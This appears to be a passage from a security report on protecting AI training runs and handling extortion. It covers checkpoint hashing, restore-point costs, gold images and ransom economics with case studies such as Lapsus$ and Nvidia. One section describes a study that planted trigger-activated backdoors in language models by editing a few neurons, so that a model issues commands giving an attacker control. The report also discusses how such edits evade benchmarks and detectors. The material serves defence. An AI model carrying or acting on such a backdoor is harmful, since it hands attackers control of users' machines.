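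Hashes also fit easily within RAND's limits on data leaving a protected site, because a month of root hashes is less than 80 KB. A thief could not reconstruct the weights from the hashes.

The developer also has to protect the tools that do the checking. An intruder could replace the verification program with one that always reports success, or swap the company's public key for their own. After an attack, engineers should run the check on a clean machine, using copies of the program and public key obtained from outside the affected network.

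### Choosing a clean restore point

How far back a developer must go depends on which systems the intruder controlled, as well as on when the intruder got in.

| What the intruder controlled | What a matching hash proves | Newest checkpoint to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage only | The file is what the training machines saved | The newest one that matches |
| The training machines | The file hasn't changed since they saved it | The last one saved before the intruder reached them |
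| The hash store or the signing key | Nothing by itself | The last one whose hash also matches a copy kept elsewhere |

Recording each checkpoint's hash when it is saved can keep a developer from having to restore a much older one. If the intruder reached only storage, a checkpoint from yesterday whose hash still matches may be safe, even though the intrusion began a month ago.

If the intruder reached the training machines, the date their access began matters, but investigators may not be able to determine it because logs expire and intruders delete them. The first suspicious login in the surviving records gives only the latest possible start date, and the intruder may have had access for some time before it. Kandula Nagaraju, for example, was logging in to NCS's test system about ten weeks before he erased it.

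Restarting from an older checkpoint means repeating more training, but lowers the risk of building on an altered one. Suppose a developer discovers an intruder on the last day of the 30-day example run. Each extra day it goes back costs about $14 million ($6.6 million in computing and $7.4 million in lost profit). Assume that if it restarts from an altered checkpoint, it finds out only after the older checkpoints have expired and has to repeat the whole run for $539 million. The chances of alteration in the table are invented.

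| Restart from | Cost of lost days | Chance that the checkpoint is altered | Expected cost of a repeated run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 25 | $70 million | 30% | $162 million | $232 million |
| Day 20 | $140 million | 10% | $54 million | $194 million |
| Day 15 | $210 million | 4% | $22 million | $232 million |
| Day 10 | $280 million | 2% | $11 million | $291 million |

Day 20 is the cheapest choice. Going back another day is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of alteration by at least 2.6 percentage points (14 ÷ 539). The calculation leaves out harm to customers who use an altered model. Including that harm would favour an earlier date.

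The developer can choose an early date only if it still has a checkpoint from then. The schedules described earlier keep locked checkpoints for a month at most, which wouldn't have been enough against an intruder who waited as long as Nagaraju did. Keeping one full training state a month for a year would add 288 TB of storage, which costs about $7,200 a month at $25 per terabyte. Each extra copy would also be another one that a thief could steal.

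### Whether behavioural tests can replace hashes

A developer with no trustworthy hashes could instead run the restored model on a fixed set of examples and compare its error rate with the one in the training log for the same step. This would catch a failed restore or crude sabotage in minutes, provided nobody had altered the log.

An ordinary test of a restored model could easily miss careful tampering. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) added hidden behaviour to three models by changing fewer than ten neurons in each. When its input contained a chosen trigger text, an altered model issued a command that could give an attacker control of the computer it was working on. A model with 8 billion parameters did so in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. A 27-billion-parameter model did so in only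 51% to 84% of cases with the trigger, but its scores on a mathematics benchmark and a test of command-line work stayed close to the original's. An ordinary test would expose the change only if it happened to include the trigger, and the attacker can choose almost any text for it.

Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that examined only a model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the checkpoints altered by this type of edit, but also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Running the models on benchmarks revealed little. For this type of edit, these results contradict Maruseac's claim in the July interview that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only by running it.

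How far a developer can rely on such a detector depends on how suspicious it already was. If 1 in 100 checkpoints is altered, about 9% of those the detector flags really are altered, so routine scanning would produce mostly false alarms. After a known intrusion the result is more informative. The day-25 checkpoint had a 30% chance of being altered, and a pass would lower that to

(0.30 × 0.086) ÷ (0.30 × 0.086 + 0.70 × 0.903) ≈ 4%.

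That would make restarting from day 25 cheaper than restarting from day 20. But this is true only if the intruder used this type of edit, and an intruder who had read the study might choose another. The models in the study also had at most 31 billion parameters, so the detector might perform differently on a model with 2 trillion.

A developer with several checkpoints from the same run can also compare them. Zeng and colleagues recommend checking a model against the version it came from, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their edits made large changes to a few. Checkpoints saved 18 minutes apart should differ slightly almost everywhere, so large changes in a few places would be suspicious. Engineers could also retrain a short stretch from an older, trusted checkpoint. The result should be close to the saved checkpoint, though not identical, for the rounding reasons given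 earlier.

These methods are worth using when the hashes are missing, or when the intruder reached the training machines and matching hashes therefore can't rule out tampering. They can't replace hashes, which detect every change to a stored file, including types of tampering nobody has thought of yet.

### The gold image

The machines that load a restored model also need checking. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends keeping a "gold image", a read-only, hashed reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently comparing the software in use with it. A mismatch may come from a break-in or a mistake, and RAND considers both worth correcting.

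RAND designed the control to keep weights secret, but notes that developers could extend it to protect the integrity of the whole system. This would suit a training cluster, where thousands of machines run the same software. After an attack, engineers could reinstall every machine from the gold image and check each one's software against that image.

Developers can check a finished model's restored weights against a 32-byte root hash instead of a gold image, which would be another copy for attackers to steal.

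Software changes more often than finished weights. RAND also calls for production systems to install critical security updates within seven days at SL3, so the developer must often revise the image. An intruder who altered an update before it went into the image would spread the change to every machine. Developers should keep older images, as they keep older checkpoints, and require a second person to approve each new image.

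### Source code

A project's code changes many times a day, so a single reference hash would soon be out of date. Most developers use Git, a program that records every version of the code and identifies each one by a hash of its files and the previous version's identifier. Altering an old version changes its identifier and those of all later versions. Engineers can detect this by comparing the restored identifiers with those in the full copy of the history that each of their computers normally holds.

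This arrangement helped protect Linux in 2011. In late August, administrators of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux source code, discovered that intruders had taken full control of a server and altered its remote-login software. Thousands of programmers had copies of the code's history, so an altered version on the site would have conflicted with theirs the next time they synchronised. Kernel.org was down for weeks while the administrators rebuilt it, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, continued publishing new versions from another site.

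The administrators of kernel.org at first believed that the intruders had entered about two weeks before they were discovered. In 2024 the security company ESET concluded that the malware had been on the site's servers since 2009. A team that used the first estimate to choose a clean backup would have been wrong by about two years, but a comparison with independent copies didn't depend on the date of the intrusion.

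Comparing copies catches changes to old code, but not a new change that an intruder submits through a stolen account, because every engineer's computer will download it as normal work. Signed commits help because each programmer signs their changes with a private key, preferably kept on a physical security key, and the server rejects unsigned ones. An intruder who controls only the server or has only a password then can't submit code in the programmer's name. One who controls the programmer's computer may still get a change signed, so the team also has to review everything submitted since the earliest plausible date of the intrusion.

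A program can contain malicious code even when its source code is clean, because attackers can tamper with the build system that turns the source into the files machines run. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code during this step, so the company's stored source looked normal. Reproducible builds can expose such tampering. Two teams build the program from the same source on separate machines and compare the hashes of the results, which should be identical. For the hashes to match, engineers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as embedded dates, and use the same version of every tool and package.

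If two teams build the same program separately and both download the same poisoned package, such as the malicious version of mistralai, the hashes of their builds will match even though the program is harmful. A developer recovering from an intrusion should check the packages it uses against their public source code and, where possible, build from copies it saved before the intrusion.

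## Threats to publish stolen code, data and weights

A developer that restores and verifies all its files still can't do anything about the copy a thief took. In data extortion, the thief can sell only a promise that nobody else will see the files. The victim can ask for samples to check that the thief has them, but it can't check that the thief later deleted them, because even a video of the deletion would cover only one copy. A victim of ordinary ransomware is better placed, since it can ask the attacker to decrypt a few files before it pays and will know within days whether the key works.

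Refusing to pay is also risky because the attackers may publish the files. Once they do, strangers download and share them, and no payment or court order will recover every copy.

### What a promise to delete is worth

Let L be the victim's loss if the files become public and R the ransom. Let p be the chance that the thief publishes after a refusal, and q the chance that the files get out even though the victim paid. Then

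expected cost of refusing = p × L

expected cost of paying = R + q × L.

The victim has to investigate the break-in, cancel stolen credentials and warn the people affected in either case, so those costs cancel out. Paying is cheaper only when

R < (p − q) × L.

Suppose publication would cost a developer $10 million, and the thief would carry out the threat 80% of the time.

| Chance of a leak after payment (q) | Most the developer should pay |
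|---|---|
| 0% | $8 million |
| 20% | $6 million |
| 50% | $3 million |
| 70% | $1 million |
| 80% | Nothing |

The same formula applies if the thief may be bluffing. If the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the thief has the files, each figure in the table falls to a quarter of its value.

q is probably higher than it looks on the day of payment. Many gangs split the work between operators, who write the software and run the site for stolen files, and affiliates, who do the break-ins for a share of the ransom. Each may keep a copy. If three people hold copies and each independently has an 80% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that all three copies are deleted is only 51%. A surviving copy with a 10% chance of leaking each year has a 41% chance of leaking within five years (1 − 0.9⁵).

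A reasonable argument for paying anyway is that a late leak may hurt less than an early one, because training methods age quickly. If a secret worth $10 million today will be worth $3 million in a year, a payment that only postpones the leak by a year saves 0.8 × $7 million, or $5.6 million. But the victim can't hold the thief to the delay, and a thief who has been paid once knows that this victim pays. The argument also fails for personal data, since birth dates and medical details stay sensitive for decades.

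A gang that published files after being paid would make later victims less likely to pay, so it has some reason to keep its promise not to publish. That incentive doesn't extend to deleting the files, because later victims can't see whether the gang did so. A gang that wants to maximise its income therefore has reason to take the payment and keep the files without publishing them.

### What thieves did after victims paid

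In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, for years one of the most active ransomware gangs, and found data that victims had paid to have deleted. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that many lawyers and incident responders had been recommending payment because they assumed LockBit had a financial reason to keep its promises. The seizure is strong evidence that LockBit didn't delete files, but weaker evidence that victims who paid were harmed, because it doesn't show that the gang ever published their data.

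In other cases, the stolen files were used against the victim again. PowerSchool, which makes record-keeping software for schools, paid a ransom after a thief copied data on millions of students and teachers in December 2024, and received a video that supposedly showed the data being deleted. In May 2025, school districts began receiving demands based on the same data. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to the original attack and received a four-year sentence.

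Change Healthcare, an American processor of medical claims, paid $22 million to the ALPHV gang in early 2024. The gang's operators vanished with the money, and an affiliate complained that it had received no share and said it still had the stolen data. In April another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment. ALPHV's operators had decided to close the business, so their need for a good reputation no longer protected the victim.

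The newest case involves Klue, whose software helps sales teams study their competitors. In June 2026, a group called Icarus broke in and took millions of customer records belonging to Klue's clients. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but Coveware says a second criminal group also had the victims' names and samples of the data. Similarly, after AT&T paid, an accomplice of the Snowflake thieves posted what he claimed were the company's call logs.

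These cases can't give a reliable value for q, because broken promises become news while a thief who deletes the files leaves no evidence of it. Coveware describes individual cases but gives no failure rate, although its title is about how common bad outcomes are. Still, the cases involve different gangs and kinds of data, and they are enough to rule out a q close to zero.

Paying also doesn't solve the victim's other problems. The company behind Canvas, an online learning platform, paid a group called ShinyHunters in May 2026 but still faced a US government investigation, according to the security consultancy S-RM (2026).

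### How many victims pay

Most victims of pure data theft now refuse to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients in such cases paid, the lowest share it had recorded. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) put the share at 19% in the third quarter of 2025, when 23% of all its clients paid. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* quotes Coveware's view that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

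Victims of encryption pay far more often. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to its four-year average. The gap between the two companies' figures is imprecise because Coveware counts organisations that hired a specialist negotiator, who may have advised them not to pay, while Sophos surveys victims in general. But the formula does predict a gap in this direction, because victims can test a decryption key.

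A few victims have paid very large sums over stolen data. These payments explain why the average payment in Coveware's cases, including those involving encryption, rose 176% in one quarter to $1.88 million while the median fell by half to $150,000. Coveware attributes much of the rise to Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential files from law firms, sometimes by sending people into the office dressed as IT support. A law firm's L is unusually high because its clients trust it with secrets and can leave.

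At a 15% payment rate, a theft brings in an average of about $22,500 if paying victims pay the median amount, or about $282,000 if they pay the mean. Both figures are rough because the payments include encryption cases, but they suggest that a data thief needs either many victims or an occasional very rich one.

### Cases at AI companies in 2026

Extortionists have reason to exaggerate a breach and victims have reason to downplay it, so the table separates what each company has confirmed from what only the attackers have claimed.

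| Company | Confirmed by the company | Claimed only by the attackers | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (May) | Break-in to a code-management system | 450 repositories, about 5 GB | $25,000 from any buyer |
| Grafana Labs | Theft of its codebase | Nothing further of note | Refused |
| Mercor (spring) | Intrusion through a poisoned package | About 4 TB of data | Not known |
| Fireworks (October) | Exposure of customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Nothing public | Not known |
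| Nvidia (November) | Possible incident at a partner | Unspecified company data | Sum unpublished |
| Nvidia (December) | Nothing specific to this claim | 650 GB of files | Sum unpublished |

In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories. It also said the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. Mistral's own advisory, closed on May 14, doesn't mention stolen repositories. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that TeamPCP posted dozens of plausible repository names but no sample files. Some names suggest internal tools for running and fine-tuning models. One, "pfizer-rfp-2025", looks like a bid for work at the drug maker Pfizer, so a leak could embarrass customers as well as Mistral. Mistral hasn't defined "core",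 so its account and TeamPCP's could both be true.

TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and set a one-week deadline. The price was $25,000, or about $56 per repository. Ignoring any effect on future extortion, if publication would have cost Mistral $1 million, paying would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of a leak by more than 2.5 percentage points. But a payment could also encourage other criminals. If it raised the chance of another million-dollar extortion by five points, that would add an expected cost of $50,000, twice the price of the files. The coverage from May doesn't establish whether anyone bought the archive.

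Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, probably faced an easier decision. The Next Web described the stolen code as already open source, but only part of Grafana's code is public, and its paid products include proprietary code. The public part lowered L, but not to zero. Grafana's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if all the stolen code were secret.

**Mercor** recruits specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers, and its customers have included OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed that it was among the many companies affected by a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free package that connects programs to AI models. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB, a figure Mercor did not confirm. Meta reportedly paused its work with the company. A theft from such a contractor can put pressure on several parties at once, since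 the files may include workers' identity documents and datasets that competing developers each paid to keep private.

**Fireworks.** The company's two October breaches are confirmed, but neither Greig nor Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) mentions a ransom demand. In the first, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. The second involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter. Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks to run AI models, heard about the incident on November 2, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that intruders might have reached potential customer data. If a demand comes, Fireworks would probably be the one to negotiate, while much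 of the harm from publication would fall on companies like Notion and their customers.

On November 18, a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen added Nvidia, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, to a site for stolen data. The listing had a countdown of about ten days and a coming-soon notice in place of a description of the files. Nvidia said it was investigating an incident that may have affected a partner and had found no sign that its own systems were involved (Ferris, 2026, *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*). Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, said the gang had previously exaggerated claims, named the wrong victims and reused old data (Matthews, 2026, *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia*). Nazarovas expected either misattributed data or a small breach.

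The countdown ended on November 28 with no known publication of Nvidia files, and the claim was still unconfirmed in early December. Most likely, The Gentlemen had little or nothing, or was still hoping for a sale. A secret payment could also explain why no files appeared, but Nvidia probably wouldn't pay a gang that hadn't shown it any.

A different gang, INC Ransom, then claimed on December 3 to hold 650 GB of Nvidia files covering projects from 2019 to 2026. *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the gang posted 25 images and set a deadline of about 21 days. This claim deserves more weight than the first because outsiders can examine the images. Paktechstan's *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* cites a researcher who found data-centre configurations and references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier, which would fit a theft from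 a partner. The gang also claims to have plans for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current data-centre platform, and details of joint projects with Oracle and Meta. Nobody has verified where the files came from.

Nvidia faced real extortion in 2022 from the original Lapsus$ gang, whose demands were unusual enough to need separate treatment.

### Why nobody has been caught ransoming frontier weights

None of these cases involves the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of such weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is probably the first Fireworks breach, which involved "incomplete models". Fireworks hasn't described them, but its customers use its service to adapt existing models, so the incomplete ones were more likely unfinished fine-tunes than a frontier developer's main product.

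Smaller models have leaked. A hacker stole the image generator of the start-up NovelAI in 2022 and put it online. In 2023 someone with research access to Meta's first LLaMA model published its weights, and in early 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an early version of a Mistral model. None of the three leaks is known to have begun with a ransom demand.

Weights are hard to steal because they are large and the best developers watch for big transfers. That can only be part of the explanation, because a compressed copy of the example model, at about 1.1 TB, is less than twice the size of the data INC Ransom claims to have stolen from Nvidia.

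Criminals also have easier ways to profit from a model, such as stealing a company's login to a commercial AI service and reselling the access, which Google's investigators call LLMjacking. Greig reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and up to $1 million before anyone cut off the access. The thief can use a frontier model without owning the computers that run it, and makes money faster than by spending months attacking a developer's best-defended system.

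Governments are probably the attackers most able to steal frontier weights, and they have little reason to demand a ransom. A state that wants the model gains more if the developer never notices the theft. A demand would prompt an investigation and might lead the developer to strengthen its defences, and the money would be trivial to a state with its own AI programme.

A gang may have stolen a frontier model and extorted its developer in secret. The developer would want to protect its reputation, and the thief would want to avoid the attention of intelligence agencies. If a gang had published a frontier model after a failed negotiation, outsiders would have noticed the files, so the lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened. It is much weaker evidence that there have been no secret thefts or payments.

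### How a threat to publish weights would differ

The thief could easily prove possession with a few megabytes from the middle of the file, which the developer could match against its own weights. That would rule out a bluff, the possibility that makes the Gentlemen's claim so hard to judge.

Leaked code mostly harms its owner and the owner's customers, who can reduce the damage by changing passwords and fixing any flaws the code reveals. There is no similar remedy for leaked weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws or helping with biological weapons, the leak may endanger people who have never dealt with the developer. The added risk depends on what is already available, and is very small if the model is no better than one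 anyone can download.

This changes the calculation of whether to pay. As an invented example, suppose publication would cost the developer $200 million and the rest of the world $1 billion in expected harm, and that the chance of publication is 50% after a refusal and 30% after a payment.

| | Counting the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of paying if q is 30% | $40 million | $240 million |
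| Value of paying if q is 45% | $10 million | $60 million |

A developer considering only its own interests would refuse a $100 million demand in every case. In the more hopeful row, the public would be better off if the developer paid. That might seem to justify a government urging payment, or even contributing to it.

The case for paying is weaker than it looks because payment would also show other thieves that stealing weights works. If it raised the chance of another theft and leak on the same scale by five percentage points, it would add 5% of $1.2 billion, or $60 million, in expected harm. That cancels the whole benefit in the lower row, even before counting the ransom, and a well-publicised payment of $100 million could easily raise the chance by more. Deleting every spare copy would also not help if the thief had already used the model or sold it to someone who would never publish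 it.

A threat to publish model weights may be less credible than a threat to publish code. A thief who posts the weights for free gives up the chance to sell them and risks being pursued by several governments. A private sale is more tempting, and the developer might never learn of it. Whether or not it paid, a developer that received a demand would therefore have to assume that others might already have the model, and warn the people who could prepare for its misuse. For the same reason, a developer can do most of the useful work before any theft. It can limit who has access to the weights and keep passwords and customers' files out of its code and datasets, which a thief is much more likely to get.

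## Extortion with demands other than money

Some extortionists demand something other than money. The most fully documented case at a company that develops AI is the attack on Nvidia in early 2022 by a group called Lapsus$.

### Lapsus$ and Nvidia

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. It announced its attacks on a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers and ran polls on whom to attack next. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, found in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group made payment demands but rarely followed up on them.

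According to Insurance Journal's (2023) account of the later trial, Lapsus$ took over accounts belonging to Nvidia's contractors on February 15 and copied 1 TB of commercially sensitive software. How it got the contractors' logins is not public. Lapsus$ and similar groups often bought stolen logins from brokers, or hijacked an employee's phone number to receive login codes. Nvidia dated the incident to February 23, which was probably the day it noticed. It told SecurityWeek that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, and that it had found no ransomware. It did not confirm the 1 TB figure.

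SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that Lapsus$ first asked for money and later added demands about Nvidia's products. One was to remove a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which RTX 30-series graphics cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia had introduced the limiter to deter miners, so that gamers could buy more of the cards. After Nvidia refused, the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. Nvidia had only about 22,500 employees at the time, so the list probably included many former staff.

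Lapsus$ then demanded that Nvidia open-source its drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a graphics card. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* reproduces the ultimatum, in which the group threatened to release Nvidia's chip designs unless the company published the drivers by Friday, March 4.

Lapsus$ was also trying to sell a way around the mining limiter for $1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*. Nobody would have bought it if Nvidia had removed the limiter. The group may have expected Nvidia to refuse, or its members may have had different goals.

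Lapsus$ published the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images with a neural network, and information about six supposed unannounced chips. In early March the leak came to about 20 GB, while the trial account gives 80 GB. Later releases or files that expand when unpacked could explain the gap. Even the larger figure is 8% of what the group said it had, and the full chip designs do not appear to have come out after the deadline.

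Nvidia hardened its network, hired outside investigators and notified the police. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the attack a "wake-up call" and promised a security policy that treats every employee as a potential threat, according to 80 Level's *NVIDIA CEO Says the Hacker Attack was a Wake-Up Call*. Huang also said Nvidia had lost no sensitive information, which is hard to reconcile with the leaked credentials.

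It also doesn't fit with the loss of two code-signing certificates, which Nvidia used to show that a program came from it. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, which run with deep access to the computer. Criminals could therefore pass off malicious drivers as Nvidia's. Later in 2022, attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware gang used a driver signed with a leaked certificate to shut down security software, according to Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*. The public database MalwareBazaar records 45 sightings of files signed with the leaked certificate, the latest in March 2026. This counts malicious files, not victims, but it shows that criminals were still using the certificate four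 years after the deadline.

### The court case and Nvidia's later decisions

British police arrested two teenagers over earlier offences in January 2022, weeks before the Nvidia attack. Both were accused of the attack at a trial in London in 2023. A judge had ruled one of them, Arion Kurtaj, unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged. It found that he had committed all 12 offences, including three of blackmail.

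The jury also convicted the other defendant, a 17-year-old whom the press could not name, of blackmail. It had cleared him of blackmailing the phone company BT, so the conviction must relate to Nvidia. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023) describes that charge as threatening to publish Nvidia's intellectual property unless the company paid. The court case was therefore about money, and accounts of it barely mention the product demands, which drew most of the publicity. In December 2023 Kurtaj received an indefinite hospital order and the other teenager an 18-month supervision requirement, according to the City of London Police. None of the group's victims has admitted paying.

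Nvidia later did part of what Lapsus$ had demanded. In May 2022, as Nvidia has described, it published the source code of the core part of its Linux drivers, starting with chips for data centres. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Embraces Open Source GPU Kernel Drivers, Starting In The Datacenter* notes that the company gave little reason for the timing and raises the hack as a possible factor. The hack was probably a minor factor at most, since two months is a short time to prepare such a release and Nvidia kept its Windows drivers closed. Nvidia also removed the mining limiter that autumn, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. Both decisions make sense without the attack, but the ultimatum made it harder for Nvidia to show that it was acting freely.

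### Sony, Ashley Madison and Google

| Victim | What the attackers demanded | Did the victim comply? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Remove the mining limiter, then open-source the drivers | No | Partial leak |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Withdraw a film | Yes, for about a week | Sony released the film after all |
| Ashley Madison, 2015 | Close the site | No | Full leak of customer data |
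| Google, 2025 | Dismiss two employees and stop an investigation | No sign that it did | No confirmed leak |

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace erased computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its emails, staff records and unreleased films. Their first message to executives had asked for money. In December they demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and threatened cinemas that showed it. The big cinema chains dropped the film, and on December 17 Sony cancelled the release. The hackers praised the decision, told Sony to remove even the trailers from the internet, and promised that its data would be safe if it made no more trouble. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement, and President Obama said Sony had made a mistake in cancelling the release. Sony released the film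 online on December 24 and in several hundred independent cinemas the next day. The hackers do not seem to have responded with another large leak, although they had already published a great deal.

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people seeking affairs. In July 2015 a group called the Impact Team said it would publish the site's customer records unless the owner, Avid Life Media, permanently shut the site and a sister site. The group accused the company of charging customers $19 to delete their profiles while keeping some of their data, and American regulators later reached the same conclusion. The company refused to close the sites, and in August the group published data on more than 30 million accounts. Other criminals soon began blackmailing individual customers. The chief executive left that month, but the site is still running.

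On September 1, 2025, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters addressed a Telegram message to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hackread's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Demand Google Fire Security Experts or Face Data Leak* reports that the group threatened to publish Google's data unless the company fired two named security researchers. SC Media's *Cyber group demands Google fire two staff* reports that the group also told Google to stop investigating it, but offered no proof that it had the data. The threat had some basis, because in August Google had disclosed that ShinyHunters, one of the gangs associated with the group, had copied business contact details from a Google database hosted by Salesforce, a maker of sales software.

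Two weeks later, Google found a fraudulent account in the system police use to request users' data. It disabled the account and said nobody had used it to obtain anything, according to ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System*. By October the group was demanding money from Salesforce, which refused to negotiate or pay (Krebs on Security, 2025).

### How the bargain changes

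A victim that can't afford a ransom can offer a smaller sum. Demands to withdraw a film, as Sony faced, or to dismiss employees, as Google faced, leave less room for compromise. A company can sometimes comply in part, for example by publishing some of its code, but a professional negotiator has less to work with when there is no sum to bargain over. Insurance also helps less, because cyber policies often reimburse a ransom and the cost of the response but are unlikely to replace the revenue a company loses by withdrawing its own product.

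Refusing usually costs less than complying. In the earlier example of a $10 million leak, a developer should give up at most $6 million if the files had a 20% chance of getting out anyway. If the thief demands that it withdraw a new model that earns $7.4 million a day in gross profit, the figure used earlier, complying would cost more than $6 million in under 20 hours, and the thief would want the model kept off the market for as long as the files exist.

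The four victims also could not have complied in secret. A company can hide a payment, but customers notice when a product disappears, and other people with grievances then learn that the company gives in to threats.

In one respect, though, such a bargain can be more stable than a payment. A victim that has withdrawn a product can bring it back if the files leak, so an attacker who really cares about the demand has a continuing reason to keep them private. An attacker who has already been paid loses little by leaking them later. This advantage exists only if the victim can undo what it did, which a company that has published its source code cannot.

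The reasoning also depends on the attacker wanting compliance, but many seem to want an audience. In 2023 a hacking group called SiegedSec stole staff records from the Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, and offered to take down its post if the laboratory researched real-life catgirls. Lapsus$ lost access to at least one victim because it boasted about the break-in while still copying files, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

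An attacker can also make money from publicity. In August 2026 someone using the name CyberLeek published stolen footage from the unreleased game Grand Theft Auto VI, supposedly to protest against its sale without discs. Kapko (2026), in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet*, reports that the footage carried cryptocurrency wallet addresses and that the leaker launched a token and offered advertising space on future leaks. A leaker who does this earns more as more people watch, and would lose the income if the company gave in. A victim should therefore check what the attacker is selling before it considers a concession.

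### Demands an AI developer might face

No public report from 2025 or 2026 describes an intruder who threatened to leak an AI developer's files unless it released weights, withdrew a model, stopped training or changed a policy. The message to Google comes closest, but it concerned two employees. The known thefts from AI companies look commercial. Greig reports that a well-known group that seeks money was behind the first Fireworks breach. In September 2026 someone offered more Mistral code for sale, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, notes that it looked much like the material from May. The senders suggested in the table are therefore inferences.

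| Demand | Who might plausibly make it | Could the sender check compliance? | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model's weights | Open-source activists, or a state or rival that wants the model | Yes, by downloading them | No |
| Withdraw a model | Opponents of the model, or an agent of a competitor | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Stop a training run | People who fear advanced AI, or a rival state | Only with help from inside | Yes, at the cost of lost time |
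| Change a policy, such as one on military customers | Employees, activists or states | Partly | Yes |

A demand that a developer release its model's weights makes more sense from someone who holds other files, such as customer records or executives' emails, than from a thief who has the weights and could post them. But an official release is worth more than a leak even to a thief who has the weights, because businesses would hesitate to build on a stolen model. Lapsus$ was in a similar position when it said it had Nvidia's source code, because other programmers couldn't lawfully use that code without Nvidia's licence.

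A demand to stop training is the hardest to enforce from outside, because a developer could announce a pause and carry on, or pause one run and start another under a different name. An insider could detect this, and could also have a sincere reason to make the demand. In September 2025, hunger strikers protested outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the race to build more powerful AI. They didn't break in or threaten to leak anything, but someone with the same worries and access to internal files could turn to extortion.

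The sender named in a demand may not be the real one. The Guardians of Peace had no public history before they attacked Sony. A competitor's agent could copy an activist's language to get a model withdrawn shortly before the competitor launches its own, but an activist or insider seems more likely, because exposure could ruin the competitor. States have more to gain from a halt than competitors do, and less to fear from prosecution.

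### Whether to concede a demand that has merit

If a developer withdrew a model under threat, other groups could see that the threat worked and copy it, including groups that want the opposite. One might then threaten the developer until it restored the model. Conceding to the group that threatened Google would have been worse, because it would have let criminals choose who investigates them. The risk of imitation is a better reason to refuse than the usual one, that each concession invites another demand. Sony's attackers did ask for more as soon as it cancelled the film, but Lapsus$ also added a demand after Nvidia refused, so Sony's concession may not have caused the new demands.

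Some demands are nevertheless right, or nearly right, on their merits. Ashley Madison should have deleted the data its customers had paid it to delete, no matter who pointed out that it hadn't. Many Linux users had wanted open drivers from Nvidia for years. If intruders found evidence that a developer was selling a model while hiding a dangerous flaw in it from users, withdrawing the model would make users safer. Leaving it on sale to avoid rewarding a threat would keep users at risk to protect the developer's reputation for firmness.

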